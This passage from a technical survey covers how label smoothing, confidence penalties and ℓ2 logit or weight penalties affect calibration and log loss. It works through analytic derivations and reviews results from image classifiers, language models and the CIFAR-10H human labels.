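With two classes the logits are a and −a. If the first label is certain, then σ(2a) + λa = 1, where σ(t) = 1/(1 + e^−t). For λ = 0.1 the solution is a = 1.064, which gives the certain label a probability of 0.894. Label smoothing would need ε = 0.21 to give the same probability. For the smudged digit, with p = (0.7, 0.2, 0.1), the same λ gives q = (0.620, 0.223, 0.157). The excess log loss is 0.018, more than four times the excess under smoothing with ε = 0.1.

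The distortion grows quickly with the number of classes, K. With K = 1,000 and λ = 0.1, a label that is certain gets a predicted probability of only 0.37, compared with 0.90 under label smoothing with ε = 0.1. Near the uniform distribution, KL(u‖q) is approximately the sum of the squared logits divided by 2K, so an ℓ2 weight of λ has about the same effect there as a smoothing weight β of Kλ, which is 100 in this example.

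Even a very strong penalty preserves the information about p. As λ increases, q approaches the uniform distribution, but the equation shows that λz approaches p − 1/K, so the logits become tiny while remaining proportional to p − 1/K. Shoham, Avidor and Israel (2021), in *An Exploration into why Output Regularization Mitigates Label Noise*, show that cross-entropy behaves like a linear loss in this limit. Adding the quadratic penalty to that linear loss gives least-squares regression on the labels. The softmax output q would then be a very poor estimate of p, but q + λz would still recover p at the minimum.

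### Label smoothing as a penalty on the logit

Beck and colleagues connect this penalty to label smoothing. With two classes, let t be the logit of the observed label minus that of the other. The smoothed loss is

(1 − ε) · log(1 + e^−t) + ε · ½ log(2 + 2 cosh t)

where cosh t = (eᵗ + e^−t)/2. The second term is the average log loss over both possible labels, so it does not depend on which label occurred. This is the form in their appendix, rewritten so that ε is spread over both labels. Their main text omits the ½, which would make the penalty twice as strong.

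The penalty is approximately log 2 + t²/8 for small t and grows only as |t|/2 for large t. Smoothing with ε = 0.1 therefore resembles an ℓ2 logit penalty with λ = 0.056 when the logits are small, but penalises large logits less.

As noted earlier, penalties of this kind make a linear classifier cluster its logits around a finite value. Beck and colleagues work out which weights achieve this when the inputs in each class follow a Gaussian distribution. They flip the sign of the inputs in one class, so that all inputs have the same mean μ and covariance Σ, a matrix describing how the features vary together. The logit w·x is then also Gaussian. For a given average logit, a convex loss is lowest when the spread is smallest, so the best weights minimise the ratio of the spread to the average. The solution points in the direction

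Σ⁻¹μ

which is Fisher's linear discriminant, a classical method that dates from 1936. Neither ε nor the exact form of the penalty affects this direction. They affect only the length of the weights, and hence the confidence.

If the two classes are equally common and Gaussian with the same covariance Σ, the true logit is 2(Σ⁻¹μ)·x. With unlimited data, a logit penalty gives a weight vector that has the right direction but is too short, so multiplying all the logits by one constant recovers p exactly. An ℓ2 penalty on the weights generally changes the direction too. As λ grows, the direction approaches that of μ, which does not account for Σ, and no rescaling of the logits can then recover p.

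The difference arises because a quadratic logit penalty on a linear classifier is a data-dependent weight penalty. It penalises weights by how much they change the logits, so it does not depend on the features' units. In simulations, Beck and colleagues found that rescaling the uninformative features changed the accuracy of classifiers trained with ordinary weight decay, but not of those trained with a logit penalty. They tried only one strength of weight decay in that comparison.

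The result about direction applies to linear classifiers on fixed features, and it is exact only for Gaussian data or for a quadratic loss with more examples than features. Beck and colleagues tested it on features from an already trained image network. Accuracy rose sharply when they added a logit penalty, but changed little as they varied the penalty's strength. They did not train the whole network with the penalty.

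In one of their idealised cases, a classifier can be perfectly accurate and still predict the wrong probabilities. One feature determines the class exactly, and the rest are noise. With any convex logit penalty and more examples than features, the trained classifier ignores the noise and makes no errors on new data, whereas an unpenalised classifier needs about twice as many examples as features to do the same. Under label smoothing with ε = 0.1, the classifier gives the correct label a probability of 0.95 at every input, although the true probability is always 1.

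## Why a biased loss can give better probabilities on limited data

With unlimited data, any shift of the minimum away from the true probabilities p makes predictions worse. On a finite training set, the unpenalised fit also differs from p, because the observed label proportions rarely match the true ones. A penalty can bring predictions closer to p if it removes more of this sampling error than it adds in bias.

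### Five observations

Suppose an input has two possible labels, the first with probability 0.9, and the training set contains five independent labels for it. Minimising cross-entropy alone makes the predicted probability of the first label equal to its observed proportion. All five are the first label 59% of the time, and the prediction is then 1. This gives zero probability to the other label, which occurs one time in ten, so KL(p‖q) is infinite. Label smoothing with ε = 0.1 predicts 0.95 instead, and the divergence is 0.021.

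Smoothing does worse in the next most likely case, a four-to-one split, which happens 33% of the time. It moves the estimate from 0.8 to 0.77 and raises the divergence from 0.037 to 0.057. Averaged over all possible samples, however, the divergence is 0.053 with smoothing and infinite without it.

An infinite loss makes the comparison look more one-sided than it is in practice, since softmax never quite reaches 1 and training stops at some point. Squared error is always finite. For n observations, the unpenalised estimate has an expected squared error of p(1 − p)/n, which is all variance. Smoothing shrinks the variance and adds a squared bias:

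(1 − ε)² · p(1 − p)/n + ε² · (p − ½)²

With five observations, the error is 0.0162 with smoothing and 0.0180 without. When p is 0.9, smoothing gives the lower error only up to 10 observations. When p is 0.6, it gives the lower error up to 455 observations, and when p is 0.99, it gives the higher error even with one. Smoothing therefore helps when labels are uncertain and there are few observations.

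The smoothing rate that minimises the expected squared error is v/[v + (p − ½)²], where p is the true probability, n is the number of observations and v = p(1 − p)/n is the variance. For p = 0.9, this rate is 0.101 with five observations and 0.0006 with a thousand, so no fixed rate suits both sample sizes.

When an input appears only once in the training set, its "observations" are the similar examples that influence its prediction. Their effective number varies between inputs and cannot be determined from the size of the data set.

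### Pseudo-counts

An older remedy for small samples is to add imaginary observations, called pseudo-counts, to the real ones. With m pseudo-counts for each of K labels, a label that occurred k times in n observations gets the probability (k + m)/(n + Km). The pseudo-counts act as a fixed prior, and their influence shrinks as real data accumulate. The table shows the estimates when there are two labels and every observation has the same label.

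| Observations | No penalty | One pseudo-count per label | Smoothing, ε = 0.1 | Pseudo-counts per label that match smoothing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 1 | 0.857 | 0.95 | 0.28 |
| 100 | 1 | 0.990 | 0.95 | 5.6 |
| 1,000 | 1 | 0.999 | 0.95 | 55.6 |

The last column comes from setting the two estimates equal, which gives m = βn/K, with β = ε/(1 − ε) as before. Label smoothing at a fixed rate therefore acts like a prior whose strength grows in proportion to the amount of data, as does a fixed ℓ2 penalty on the average loss.

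*The Role of n-gram Smoothing in the Age of Neural Networks* (Malagutti, Buinovskij and colleagues, 2024) states a theorem that seems to contradict this. It concerns n-gram models, which estimate the next word by counting what followed the same few preceding words (the context) in the training text. According to the theorem, label smoothing with weight β is equivalent to adding a constant β/K to every count. But the proof adds the penalty once for each distinct context, whereas the paper's objective, like ordinary training, adds it every time the context occurs.

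With β = 0.11, the theorem's version adds a total of 0.11 imaginary words after any context, while ordinary label smoothing adds 1.1 after a context that occurred 10 times and 11,000 after one that occurred 100,000 times. The theorem is correct for a penalty applied once per context, and the bias of that penalty fades as data accumulate.

### Logistic regression with many features

Sampling error can remain large even when examples far outnumber weights. In *A Modern Maximum-Likelihood Theory for High-dimensional Logistic Regression*, Sur and Candès (2018) analysed unpenalised logistic regression in which the number of features, d, and the number of examples, n, grow in a fixed ratio. They assumed independent Gaussian features and labels that follow the logistic model exactly. Textbook theory instead keeps d fixed while n grows, and implies that the fitted weights are nearly unbiased. Practitioners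 often trust this theory when they have five or ten examples per feature.

With 4,000 examples, 800 features and true logits with a variance of 5, the fitted weights were on average 1.499 times too large. With ten examples per feature instead of five, the factor was 1.168. Simulated genetic features, which take only the values 0, 1 and 2, gave the same inflation as Gaussian ones. If there are too many features or the labels are too predictable, the classes become separable and no finite fit exists. This happens even when the features carry no information about the label, once the number of features exceeds half the number of examples.

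Sur and Candès' constants imply that predictions of 95% are right only about 75% of the time with five examples per feature, and about 87% of the time with ten.

Bai, Mei and colleagues (2021), in *Don't Just Blame Over-parametrization for Over-confidence*, proved that under the same kind of assumptions, and when d/n is small enough, unpenalised logistic regression is overconfident at every confidence level above 0.5. The gap between confidence and accuracy is roughly proportional to d/n. In the textbook setting, the gap is equally likely to be positive or negative. Their simulations used 100 features and values of d/n from 0.01 to 0.25, and the results almost matched the theory.

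Bai and colleagues also tested the claim on real images, fitting a softmax model to five classes of CIFAR-10, with 25,000 images and 3,072 features. They then drew new labels from the fitted model, so that the model was exactly right for them, and trained a new classifier, which was overconfident too. They also constructed a replacement for the logistic function that leads to slight underconfidence, though only for predictions between 0.50 and 0.51, which shows that overconfidence is not mathematically inevitable.

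Their formula shows where the overconfidence comes from. Let w be the true weight vector, ŵ the fitted one and θ the angle between them. Among inputs that receive confidence c, the accuracy is the average of

σ(a · σ⁻¹(c) + b · G), with a = ‖w‖ cos θ / ‖ŵ‖ and b = ‖w‖ sin θ

where G is a standard normal variable and σ⁻¹(c) is the logit that corresponds to c. A fitted vector that is too long makes a smaller than 1, which lowers the accuracy. A fitted vector that points in a slightly wrong direction makes b positive, and averaging σ over the resulting noise pulls the accuracy towards ½.

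Unbiased weights would therefore still give overconfident predictions. In the case with five training examples per feature, dividing all the weights by 1.499 removes their average bias. Inputs that had a confidence of 95% then have a confidence of 88%, but the classifier is still right on only about 75% of them. To offset the noise, a must exceed 1, which requires ŵ to be shorter than w. In this model, a classifier trained on limited data can be calibrated only if its weights are biased towards zero, and a penalty is one way to produce that bias.

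### Label smoothing in the same setting

Sterzinger and Kosmidis (2023), in *Diaconis-Ylvisaker prior penalized likelihood for p/n → κ ∈ (0,1) logistic regression*, extended the theory to a penalty that replaces each label y with αy + (1 − α)/2. This is two-class label smoothing with ε = 1 − α. The penalised fit always exists, even when the classes are separable.

Rigon and Aliverti proposed the rate ε = d/(n + d), where d is the number of features and n is the number of examples. This rate gives the penalty the same total weight as d imaginary examples, however many real ones there are, so the penalty behaves like pseudo-counts. With 800 features, ε is 0.167 for 4,000 examples and 0.01 for 80,000.

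How well this rate works depends on how predictable the labels are. With five examples per feature and true logits with a variance of 0.9, the fitted weights were on average 0.91 times the true ones. With twenty examples per feature and a variance of 100, they were about half the true ones, even though ε was 0.048. Most labels in the second case are nearly certain, and smoothing also did harm when labels were nearly certain in the example with repeated observations.

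For many combinations of d/n and signal strength, Sterzinger and Kosmidis could compute a rate that makes the average bias of the weights zero. This rate rises with d/n and falls as the labels become more predictable. By the argument above, it is too low for calibration, because unbiased weights leave the predictions overconfident.

### Choosing the strength of an ℓ2 penalty

Bai and colleagues note that an ℓ2 penalty will generally reduce the calibration error if it shortens the fitted vector without much damage to its direction. Clarté, Loureiro and colleagues (2022), in *Theoretical characterization of uncertainty in high-dimensional linear classification*, work out how the error depends on λ. Their features are also Gaussian, but the labels follow a probit model. The true probability of the first label is Φ(s/τ), where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution, s is the weighted sum of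 the features under the true weights and τ sets the noise. For a logistic classifier, the gap between confidence c and accuracy is

c − Φ( (m/r) · σ⁻¹(c) / √(1 − m²/r + τ²) )

Here m is the average product of the fitted and true weights, and r is the average squared fitted weight. Both depend on λ through equations that must be solved numerically, so no simple formula gives the λ that calibrates the classifier. The classifier is overconfident when λ is small and underconfident when λ is large, so for a given confidence level, some λ in between must make the gap zero.

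The same λ may not work at every confidence level, because Φ and σ have slightly different shapes. This mismatch also leaves a small error that more data cannot remove. With τ = 2 and no penalty, the gap at confidence 0.75 levelled off at about 0.001. Below about 2.4 examples per feature, the classes were separable and the gap was 0.25, so predictions at that confidence were correct only half the time.

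Engineers choose λ on validation data. Clarté and colleagues compared the λ with the lowest validation log loss to the λ with the fewest validation errors. Both gave nearly the same test error and test loss, but choosing by log loss usually made the model much less overconfident. For example, it gave clearly better calibration with five examples per feature and no label noise. With many examples per feature and noisy labels, choosing by errors gave better calibration.

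Better calibration did not always mean better individual probabilities. Clarté and colleagues also computed the best prediction that the training data allow for each input. Among inputs with confidence 0.75, these best predictions varied more when they chose λ by log loss than when they chose it by error rate. This variation adds to the grouping loss.

The trade-off also appears outside this model. *L₂-Regularized Empirical Risk Minimization Guarantees Small Smooth Calibration Error* (2025) reports experiments on one-dimensional data with known probabilities, in which an intermediate λ gave the lowest calibration error. For penalised logistic regression, Berta and colleagues derive formulas for the calibration part of the log loss and for the remainder, each as a function of λ.

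### Smoothing that differs by example

The best predictions in Clarté and colleagues' analysis are Bayesian averages of the predicted probability over all possible weight vectors, with each vector weighted by its probability given the data. Clarté and colleagues prove that this average is calibrated at every confidence level if the noise level and the distribution of the true weights are known.

The exact average requires too much computation for large models. Variational learning approximates it by training a Gaussian distribution over the weights instead of a single weight vector. The objective is the loss averaged over that distribution, plus the distribution's KL divergence from a prior.

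Yang, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Variational Learning Induces Adaptive Label Smoothing*, show that this amounts to changing the labels. In logistic regression, let z be the logit under randomly drawn weights and z̄ the logit at the mean weights. The gradient of the averaged loss for one example is (E[σ(z)] − y)x. Adding and subtracting σ(z̄) gives

[σ(z̄) − (y + δ)] · x, with δ = σ(z̄) − E[σ(z)]

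With a Gaussian prior, each training step is therefore an ordinary ℓ2-penalised step in which y + δ replaces the label y.

The shift δ depends on the example. If z has a variance of 1, δ is 0.036 at z̄ = 2 but only 0.0016 at z̄ = 6, where the prediction is almost certain. δ is also roughly proportional to the variance, so at z̄ = 2 a variance of 0.01 reduces it to 0.0004. When the method learns the variance, more data normally make the weights less uncertain, so the shift should fade. A uniform rate changes every label by the same amount, however much data there is.

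Yang and colleagues call this label smoothing, but the shift points towards the model's current prediction rather than the uniform distribution. An example with label 1 and z̄ = 2 gets a target of 1.036, which makes the mean weights more confident. The moderation comes from averaging predictions over the weights, which in this example gives a probability of 0.845, compared with 0.881 at the mean weights.

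The result is exact for logistic regression. For neural networks, Yang and colleagues keep only the first-order term of an approximation. That term is random and averages to zero, so it describes noise in the labels more than a consistent shift. In their experiments, the variational method IVON changed the labels of oddly written MNIST digits most and those of typical digits least. On versions of CIFAR-100 with deliberately wrong labels, learned variances gave higher accuracy than fixed ones. With 20% of the labels changed to the next class, IVON was 9.1 percentage points more accurate than the best-tuned label smoothing, but accuracy does not show whether its probabilities were also closer to p.

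## Measured effects on calibration and held-out log loss

The theory predicts that a penalty moves predictions closer to the true distribution p when a network overfits, and further from p when the network does not. Held-out log loss tests this directly, because the entropy H(p) is the same for every model on the same test set. If one model's log loss is 0.05 nats lower than another's, its average divergence from p is also 0.05 nats lower, apart from sampling error.

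ECE does not support this inference, because it uses only the confidence in the chosen label. For the smudged digit, with p = (0.7, 0.2, 0.1), the output (0.7, 0.15, 0.15) has the right confidence but a divergence of 0.017. Label smoothing tends to cause this kind of error, since it pulls the probabilities of all the wrong labels towards the same value. ECE and log loss can therefore move in opposite directions, as they do in several of the experiments below.

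### Perplexity on the Penn Treebank

Early evidence that the penalties can improve log loss comes from language modelling. Pereyra and colleagues trained a two-layer LSTM, a recurrent network with 66 million weights, to predict the next word in the Penn Treebank. All versions used dropout, which switches off random units during training. The last column of the table gives the logarithm of the test perplexity.

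| Training | Validation perplexity | Test perplexity | Test log loss per word |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dropout only | 82.2 | 78.4 | 4.362 |
| Label smoothing, ε = 0.1 | 78.9 | 76.6 | 4.339 |
| Confidence penalty, β = 2 | 77.8 | 74.7 | 4.313 |

The confidence penalty lowered the log loss by about 0.05 nats per word, raising the probability of a typical test word by about 5%. Label smoothing gave about half that improvement. The comparison has weaknesses, since its baseline is a figure Zaremba and colleagues published in 2014 and none of the results has an error bar. A different form of dropout had already reached a perplexity of 75.2 with a network of the same size, and the best architecture of the time reached 66.0.

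The weight β = 2 looks far too strong. With a vocabulary of 10,000 words and unlimited data, the equation for the minimiser assigns a probability of only 0.075 to a word that is certain to come next. If the next word is equally likely to be any of ten, each gets 0.0105 instead of 0.1, which adds 2.25 nats to the log loss.

A strong penalty can still help because it reduces overfitting. The training text has fewer than a million words and the network trained on it for 55 epochs, so without a penalty the network could assign very high probabilities to words it had memorised.

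Overfitting is probably not the whole explanation, though. A log loss of 4.31 at the minimum for β = 2 would require the next word to be about as predictable as a choice among eight equally likely words, and the network to have learned the true probabilities exactly. The effective weight on the penalty per word was therefore probably lower. The printed loss sums the log loss over examples but includes only one entropy term, so the program may have summed the log loss and averaged the entropy. The result is good evidence for penalising confidence on a small text, but not for using β = 2 in a loss averaged over words.

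### Calibration and recalibration, 2017 to 2021

Studies of image classifiers focused on ECE. Guo and colleagues varied the weight decay of a 110-layer residual network on CIFAR-100 and found that calibration kept improving as weight decay rose well past the value that gave the best accuracy. Tuning weight decay for accuracy therefore tends to leave it too low for the best calibration. To improve calibration, Guo and colleagues used temperature scaling, which divides all logits by a constant T chosen to minimise log loss on validation data. It cut the ECE of such a network from 0.165 to 0.013 without changing any predicted label.

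Müller and colleagues then showed that label smoothing achieves much of the same improvement during training. The table gives their ECE values.

| Network and data | One-hot labels | Label smoothing | One-hot labels, then temperature scaling |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-56, CIFAR-100 | 0.150 | 0.024 (ε = 0.05) | 0.021 |
| Inception-v4, ImageNet | 0.071 | 0.035 (ε = 0.1) | 0.022 |
| Transformer, English to German | 0.056 | 0.019 (ε = 0.1) | 0.018 |

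In translation, the smoothed model had better calibration and a better BLEU score than the model trained on one-hot labels, but a worse log loss. This may be because the population minimiser for smoothing with ε = 0.1 gives a probability of only 0.90 to a word that is certain to come next. The log loss on that word is then 0.105 nats, twice the improvement from the confidence penalty on the Penn Treebank. A model can have this extra loss and still be well calibrated on average.

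The penalties may no longer improve calibration if the network is recalibrated after training, for example by temperature scaling. In *Rethinking Calibration of Deep Neural Networks*, Wang, Feng and Zhang (2021) compared ordinary cross-entropy with several regularised alternatives, including label smoothing and focal loss, on data sets such as CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100. The regularised networks had lower ECE before recalibration, but afterwards the networks trained on plain cross-entropy tended to have lower ECE. They concluded that regularisation had removed information that recalibration needs.

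Part of the difficulty is that smoothing shrinks logits by different proportions, so no single temperature can correct them all. With two classes and ε = 0.1, the ideal logit shrinks by 10% when the true probability is 0.6 and by 23% when it is 0.95. The result also fits Roschewitz and colleagues' finding that combining both penalties no longer had a consistent advantage after recalibration.

### Four losses compared on log loss and ECE

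Kladny and colleagues compare the test log loss and expected calibration error (ECE) of cross-entropy, label smoothing, the confidence penalty and focal loss. The table gives the log loss, with ECE in parentheses. PathMNIST contains images of nine types of tissue, and the BBC task is to sort news articles into five topics after training on 200 articles.

| Task and network | Cross-entropy | Label smoothing | Confidence penalty | Focal loss |
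|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, small convolutional | 1.004 (0.162) | 0.657 (0.112) | 0.731 (0.130) | 0.661 (0.117) |
| CIFAR-100, small convolutional | 3.072 (0.287) | 2.292 (0.147) | 2.254 (0.152) | 2.341 (0.161) |
| PathMNIST, small convolutional | 2.018 (0.151) | 0.589 (0.109) | 0.917 (0.110) | 0.939 (0.112) |
| BBC News, RoBERTa | 0.109 (0.032) | 0.115 (0.033) | 0.094 (0.050) | 0.092 (0.051) |
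| ImageNet, vision transformer | 2.175 (0.200) | 2.180 (0.159) | 1.972 (0.161) | 1.578 (0.093) |
| CIFAR-10, ResNet-18 | 0.197 (0.042) | 0.259 (0.096) | 0.181 (0.039) | 0.223 (0.094) |
| CIFAR-100, ResNet-18 | 1.696 (0.163) | 1.678 (0.107) | 1.799 (0.157) | 1.583 (0.112) |

For the first four rows, Kladny and colleagues tuned each penalty to minimise validation log loss, searching ε from 0 to 1, β from 0 to 10 and the focal parameter γ from 0 to 5. For the last three, they used the defaults ε = 0.1, β = 0.1 and γ = 2.

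All three alternatives clearly beat cross-entropy on the small convolutional networks. On PathMNIST, the cross-entropy network classified 83% of the images correctly, yet its log loss of 2.018 was almost as high as the log 9 = 2.197 of a uniform guess. It must have assigned extremely high probabilities to some wrong classes. Label smoothing cut the log loss by 71% with almost the same accuracy.

However, the set-up favours the penalties. Every network in these three rows trained for 200 epochs at a constant learning rate, and Kladny and colleagues scored it at the end. Cross-entropy would have done better with early stopping, a standard precaution against overfitting. The table also has no recalibrated networks.

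The results were different for ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10. This network already had weight decay and reached about 95% accuracy with every loss. Smoothing raised its log loss by 0.062, several times the standard error, and more than doubled its ECE, to 0.096. Since accuracy was 0.949, average confidence could exceed it by at most 0.051, so some of this ECE must come from underconfidence. Most of it probably does, because smoothing sets a target of 0.91 for the observed label. The confidence penalty, which at β = 0.1 barely lowers the probability of a label that is certain, slightly improved both measures.

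These results fit the trade-off between bias and sampling error. Smoothing lowered the log loss most where cross-entropy had overfitted badly, and raised it where cross-entropy was already close to calibrated. However, the smoothing rates differ between the two groups, and a rate tuned for ResNet-18 would presumably have raised the log loss less.

ECE would have been a poor substitute for log loss here. On ImageNet, label smoothing lowered the ECE by a fifth while the log loss stayed the same. On BBC News, the confidence penalty and focal loss gave a higher ECE than cross-entropy but a slightly lower log loss, although the improvement in log loss is within sampling error. The error bars come from resampling the test set, so they do not include variation between training runs.

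The focal loss had the lowest log loss in three of the seven rows, even though its minimum is not at p. On ImageNet it lowered the log loss by 0.6 with no real change in accuracy.

Kladny and colleagues' own loss, PENEX, has a biased softmax output but an exact correction. For one example it is exp(−αz(y)) + ρ Σₖ exp z(k), where α and ρ are positive constants. Setting the derivative of the expected loss to zero gives

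α p(k) · exp(−αz(k)) = ρ · exp z(k), and so p(k) ∝ exp[(1 + α) z(k)]

Multiplying the logits by 1 + α before the softmax therefore recovers p at the minimum. With this correction, PENEX had a log loss of 0.646 on the small CIFAR-10 network and 2.140 on the small CIFAR-100 network, both lower than for any of the four losses in the table. Its log loss was higher than for all three alternatives to cross-entropy on PathMNIST (1.200), and higher than for all four losses on BBC News (0.124).

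### The *probly* benchmark

The benchmark in *probly* evaluates label smoothing at ε = 0.1 on tasks that use a model's uncertainty. It does not report ECE or log loss for smoothing, so it gives only indirect evidence about the quality of the probabilities.

In selective prediction, a classifier declines to answer when its output has high entropy. The benchmark score is the accuracy on the remaining inputs, averaged as the share of declined inputs goes from 0 to 1. Label smoothing lowered this score from 0.927 to 0.905 for a ResNet-50 on ImageNet, and from 0.993 to 0.979 for a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10. Temperature scaling also lowered the ImageNet score, to 0.914, although it never changes the chosen label. The score depends on how entropy ranks the inputs, and a method meant to improve calibration can make that ranking worse.

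A second task in the benchmark is to detect images from outside the training data. The score is the probability that such an image receives a higher uncertainty than a familiar one. Smoothing reduced the score from 0.872 to 0.767 for outside images resembling CIFAR-10, but barely changed it on ImageNet (0.777 without smoothing and 0.778 with it).

Label smoothing helped in active learning, where a program chooses which examples people should label next. When the program chose the examples with the smallest difference between the top two predicted probabilities, smoothing raised the average accuracy over the labelling rounds from 0.959 to 0.971 on a set of handwritten letters, and from 0.815 to 0.819 on CIFAR-10. Each round trains a network on only a few thousand examples, so smoothing may help by reducing overfitting.

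### Smoothing during instruction tuning

Instruction tuning turns a pretrained language model into an assistant by training it further on instructions and good responses. Huang, Lu and Zeng (2025), in *Calibrated Language Models and How to Find Them with Label Smoothing*, found that this step makes models overconfident and tested label smoothing as a remedy. They tuned three open models on three instruction sets, with ε = 0 (one-hot labels) or ε = 0.1. The table shows the resulting ECE on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering many subjects, first with one-hot labels and then with smoothing.

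| Model | Alpaca | Tulu3Mixture | OpenHermes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B | 0.134 → 0.094 | 0.096 → 0.028 | 0.071 → 0.014 |
| LLaMA3-8B | 0.113 → 0.073 | 0.050 → 0.012 | 0.038 → 0.016 |
| Gemma2-2B | 0.343 → 0.125 | 0.341 → 0.020 | 0.353 → 0.016 |

Smoothing lowered the ECE in all nine cases, and accuracy changed by at most 0.011. The improvement also appeared on two other multiple-choice tests.

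The shift in the population minimiser cannot explain much of this. Gemma2-2B has a vocabulary of 256,000 tokens, so smoothing adds only 0.1/256,000, or about 0.0000004, to each token's target probability. This hardly alters the relative probabilities of the four answers. Smoothing must therefore work mainly by changing what the network learns from the instruction data, for instance because the loss no longer keeps falling as the logits move further apart.

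Smoothing helped less in small models. Among LLaMA3 models, the improvement shrank from 8 billion parameters to 3 billion and again to 1 billion. Huang and colleagues explain this by a limit on how confident such models can be. The last layer multiplies a vector h of D hidden values by a matrix C to produce V logits, one for each token. If C lengthens a vector by a factor of at most σ_C, and no entry of h is larger than σ_h in size, the logit vector has a length of at most

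ρ√D, with ρ = σ_C · σ_h

The sharpest distribution within this limit has one high logit and V − 1 equal low ones. The gap between them is almost exactly ρ√D when V is large, so the highest possible probability is about

1 / [1 + (V − 1) · exp(−ρ√D)]

A smaller hidden size D reduces the largest logit gap a model can produce, while a larger vocabulary increases the gap needed for a confident prediction. Giving one token a probability of 0.9 requires a gap of 12.6 with 32,000 tokens and 14.7 with 256,000. If this explanation is right, a small model with a large vocabulary cannot become very overconfident, so label smoothing has little to correct. Consistent with this, smoothing changed the first-generation Gemma-2B less than LLaMA3.2-1B, which has the same hidden size but a smaller vocabulary.

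The bound is correct, but it probably doesn't explain the results. It treats ρ as fixed, although training can increase ρ. It also concerns confidence over the whole vocabulary, whereas the exam results depend on confidence among four answers. A probability of 0.9 for one of four answers needs a logit gap of only log 27 ≈ 3.3, whatever the size of the vocabulary.

Gemma2-2B is a further difficulty because it has a large vocabulary and a hidden size of only 2,304, yet it was the most overconfident model in the table and benefited most from smoothing. Huang and colleagues attribute this to Gemma2's cap on the logits. But a cap can only shrink logits, which by itself makes high confidence harder to reach. The weaker effect in small models therefore lacks a convincing explanation.

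### The multilingual follow-up

In *Investigating the Multilingual Calibration Effects of Language Model Instruction-Tuning*, Huang, Lu and colleagues (2026) asked whether the benefit extends to languages that are rare or absent in the tuning data. They again used ε = 0.1 and tested the models on GlobalMMLU, which has the same four-option questions in 42 languages. The table shows the average ECE.

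| Model | Before tuning | OpenHermes, one-hot → smoothed | Tulu3Mixture, one-hot → smoothed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma2-2B | 0.051 | 0.317 → 0.044 | 0.185 → 0.043 |
| Mistral-7B | 0.041 | 0.053 → 0.043 | 0.066 → 0.046 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.023 | 0.071 → 0.032 | 0.073 → 0.038 |

Ordinary tuning worsened calibration in all six cases, and smoothing reversed most or all of the decline. In Yoruba, which is not in the tuning data, ordinary tuning made the models more confident but no more accurate. Smoothing reduced that excess confidence without changing the accuracy.

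A second test, MMLU-ProX, covers 29 languages with up to ten options per question. Smoothing also lowered the average ECE on this test, but some of the figures are hard to reconcile. For the untuned Llama model, Huang and colleagues report an average entropy of 0.391, which implies an average confidence of at least 0.67. Its accuracy of 0.192 and ECE of 0.143 imply an average confidence of at most 0.34. Unless entropy and ECE were computed from different probabilities, at least one of these numbers is wrong, so the GlobalMMLU results are safer to rely on.

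Both studies judge smoothing by calibration error on multiple-choice questions, not by log loss on held-out text. They show that smoothing can make a tuned model's confidence match its accuracy more closely. They don't show whether smoothing moves the model's next-word distribution closer to p, and the earlier translation results give reason to doubt that it does. The models tested are also much smaller than today's leading systems.

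### Underconfident models and smoothing in both directions

The case for these penalties assumes that models are overconfident, which is no longer true of all models. Minderer and colleagues (2021) found in *Revisiting the Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* that the newest image classifiers of the time, especially those without convolutions, were among the best calibrated. The three untuned language models were also close to calibrated on GlobalMMLU. When a model is already close to calibrated, smoothing can make it underconfident, as it did with ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10. Huang and colleagues themselves note that smoothing does not help underconfident models, because it always mixes in the uniform distribution.

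The smoothing rate can also be negative, which sharpens predictions instead of flattening them. With ε = −0.1, the smudged digit labelled 4 gets the target (1.067, −0.033, −0.033). If its true distribution p is (0.7, 0.2, 0.1), the expected loss is lowest at (0.737, 0.187, 0.077), which is sharper than p.

Negative rates are less stable than positive ones because the loss on a single example contains the term 0.033 · log q(k) for each wrong label, which falls without limit as q(k) approaches 0. The expected loss has a minimum only if every label's true probability is above |ε|/[K(1 + |ε|)], which is 0.03 in this example. Most images have at least one label below this threshold. A method that smooths in both directions therefore needs a limit on the logits or early stopping, as well as validation data to choose the direction for each model.

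## Comparisons with known and human label distributions

Held-out log loss can rank models but cannot show how far any of them is from the true distribution p. Measuring that distance requires knowing p, which one label per input does not reveal. For example, a label of 4 looks the same whether it was drawn from p = (0.7, 0.2, 0.1) or p = (1, 0, 0).

Researchers can calculate the true label probabilities, p, exactly at every input if they generate the data from a known formula, but the problem is then artificial. For real data, they can ask many people to label the same input and use the proportions of their answers as a rough estimate of p.

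### CIFAR-10H as an estimate of p

The best-known set of human labels is CIFAR-10H, from *Human uncertainty makes classification more robust* (Peterson, Battleday and colleagues, 2019). Peterson and colleagues paid 2,571 people on Amazon Mechanical Turk to each sort 200 of the 10,000 CIFAR-10 test images into the ten classes as quickly and accurately as they could. The images are only 32 pixels wide and sometimes hard to recognise. Every 20 trials, participants saw an obvious image as an attention check, and the 14 who scored below 75% on these checks were excluded. The remaining participants gave 511,400 judgments, about 51 per image.

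Annotators disagreed little about most images. *Loss-Shift Transfer via Bayes Quotients* (2026) reports an average entropy of 0.148 nats for the human label distributions, and its figures imply that the most popular label received 95.6% of the votes on average.

Peterson and colleagues argue that training on the majority label assumes every other label has probability zero, and that the human proportions should be closer to p. But these proportions are only a proxy for p, because CIFAR-10's official labels did not come from 51 people answering quickly. Some of the votes are accidental, and even 51 votes are a small sample, since a label with a true probability of 2% gets no votes 36% of the time.

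Their results show the difference. They fine-tuned networks already trained on CIFAR-10, using several kinds of label, and measured the cross-entropy between the human label distributions and the networks' predictions. One alternative was mixup, which trains on blends of two images, with their one-hot labels blended in the same proportions.

| Network | No fine-tuning | One-hot labels | Mixup | Average human labels for the class | Human labels for the image |
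|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pre-activation ResNet | 0.75 | 0.65 | 0.40 | 0.44 | 0.35 |
| VGG | 0.71 | 0.54 | 0.47 | 0.42 | 0.34 |
| DenseNet | 0.61 | 0.59 | 0.36 | 0.39 | 0.32 |
| PyramidNet | 0.54 | 0.51 | 0.49 | 0.36 | 0.28 |

Fine-tuning on each image's human labels brought all four networks much closer to the human distributions. However, their log loss on the official labels was slightly higher than after fine-tuning on one-hot labels, for example 0.17 rather than 0.14 for DenseNet. If the human proportions were the true probabilities of the official labels, one would expect that log loss to be lower.

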